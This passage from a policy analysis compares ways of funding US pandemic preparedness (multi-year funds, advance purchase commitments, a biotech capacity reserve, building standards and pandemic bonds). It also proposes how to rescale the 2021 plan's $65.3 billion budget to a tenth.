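Multi-year funds give suppliers and staff more certainty than annual ones, but they are not fully secure. In 2004 Congress set aside $5.6 billion for Project BioShield over ten years, so that companies could see a market before they started work. Later Congresses moved part of the money to other programmes, and BioShield has been funded yearly since 2014. The length of funding also varies for no obvious scientific reason. KFF's *Senate Committee on Appropriations Releases FY 2027 Department of State, Foreign Operations* (2026) notes that the Senate's 2027 bill makes HIV money available for five years but money for the vaccine funder CEPI for only one.

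Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want their early warning trust fund to be multi-year too, and to pay matching grants to states. Matching makes federal money go further and gives each state a stake in the system. But a poor state may be unable to fund its share, leaving a gap in the system, and an outbreak there will still spread to its neighbours.

**Advance purchase commitments** are promises to buy a product that doesn't exist yet. A government might promise to buy 30 million respirators at $20 each if a company proves that they last 20 years in storage. It would pay $600 million if a company succeeded and nothing otherwise. In 2009 donors made a similar $1.5 billion commitment for pneumococcal vaccines in poor countries. It helped to expand supply, but manufacturers had already done much of the scientific work, so it is weaker evidence that a commitment can lead to an invention. American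 agencies also can't normally promise money that Congress hasn't appropriated, so the $600 million would have to sit in an account while companies tried to develop the respirator. These commitments also require a product specification, which a buyer can't write for a vaccine against an unknown virus.

Paying for capacity makes more sense in that case. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues propose a reserve modelled on the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, in which airlines promise aircraft to the military in an emergency and get government business in peacetime. Biotechnology companies would promise laboratories, computing and factories. The White House reached a similar view in 2021, judging that keeping vaccine factories idle wasn't feasible and that plants should make other products until a pandemic came.

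**Building standards** shift the cost from the treasury to owners and survive a change of government better than grants do, but they take effect very slowly. If owners build or refit 2% of floor space a year, a new clean-air rule covers about a fifth of it after ten years. Stopping the spread of a disease with an R of 3 would require covering more than two thirds of floor space, even with perfect barriers, and that would take more than 30 years.

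**Private finance** has a discouraging precedent. In 2017 the World Bank sold $320 million of pandemic bonds, whose buyers would lose money if an outbreak met set conditions. The bonds paid nothing for the Ebola epidemic that began in Congo in 2018, because too few people had died in a second country. For COVID-19 they paid about $196 million, but only in April 2020, when the virus had already reached almost every country. The strict conditions protected investors. The proposed trust fund would also release emergency money automatically, but it would have no investors to protect, so its designers should accept some payments for outbreaks that turn out to be minor.

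None of the four funding methods suits every measure. Detection and trial networks need staff every year, so a multi-year fund fits them best. Respirators are easy to specify and store, so they are good candidates for a purchase commitment.

### Rescaling a plan when a tenth of the money arrives

If the American plan of 2021 had received $6.5 billion over ten years instead of $65.3 billion, cutting every line by 90% would have wrecked several programmes, even though it is the obvious response and the least contentious. All early warning and monitoring would have received $54 million a year, about half the cost of Grimm's national sequencing system. The $310 million for protective equipment would have bought $30 respirators for only about a fifth of the 50 million essential workers.

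The last column below gives one alternative, in billions of dollars. It is a judgement, and an official worried about different threats would choose different figures.

| Item | 2021 plan | Equal cut | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccines | 24.2 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Treatments and diagnostic tests | 16.8 | 1.7 | 0 |
| Early warning and monitoring | 5.4 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Protective equipment and clean air | 3.1 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
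| Regulators and trial networks | 1.6 | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| Laboratory safety, screening and deterrence | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Health departments, work abroad, supplies and management | 12.2 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Total | 65.3 | 6.5 | 6.5 |

The rescaled budget fully funds programmes that would be nearly useless if only partly funded. A trial network that can't enrol enough patients can't produce conclusive results, so it keeps its full $1.6 billion. Respirators get enough to equip every essential worker at a mid-range price, and detection gets its full $100 million a year. Health departments keep a little money so that they have staff to respond to an alarm.

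Vaccines lose the most funding. The plan aimed to cover all 26 families of viruses known to infect people, at an average of about $0.9 billion each, so $1.6 billion would finish fewer than two. The money would be better spent on designing prototype vaccines for a handful of families and taking them through small trials, leaving large trials and factories for later. Some of it should go to research on smaller doses, which would avoid a great deal of factory building if it worked. The White House calculated that 20 billion doses would take Pfizer and BioNTech's five plants about three years, but under four months if each dose needed a tenth of the material.

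The official also has to ask whether the tenth will arrive once or every year. If it comes as a single payment after a scare, it should go on things that last, such as respirators, laboratory equipment and agreed trial plans, because staff hired with it will lose their jobs when it runs out. A steady $650 million a year can pay for the staff that detection depends on.

Officials have to scale back a plan's promises when its budget shrinks. The 2021 plan promised a vaccine within 100 days and enough for every American within 130. An official who keeps those targets after losing nine tenths of the money will mislead hospitals and local governments, which may delay their own preparations because they expect doses that nobody has paid for.
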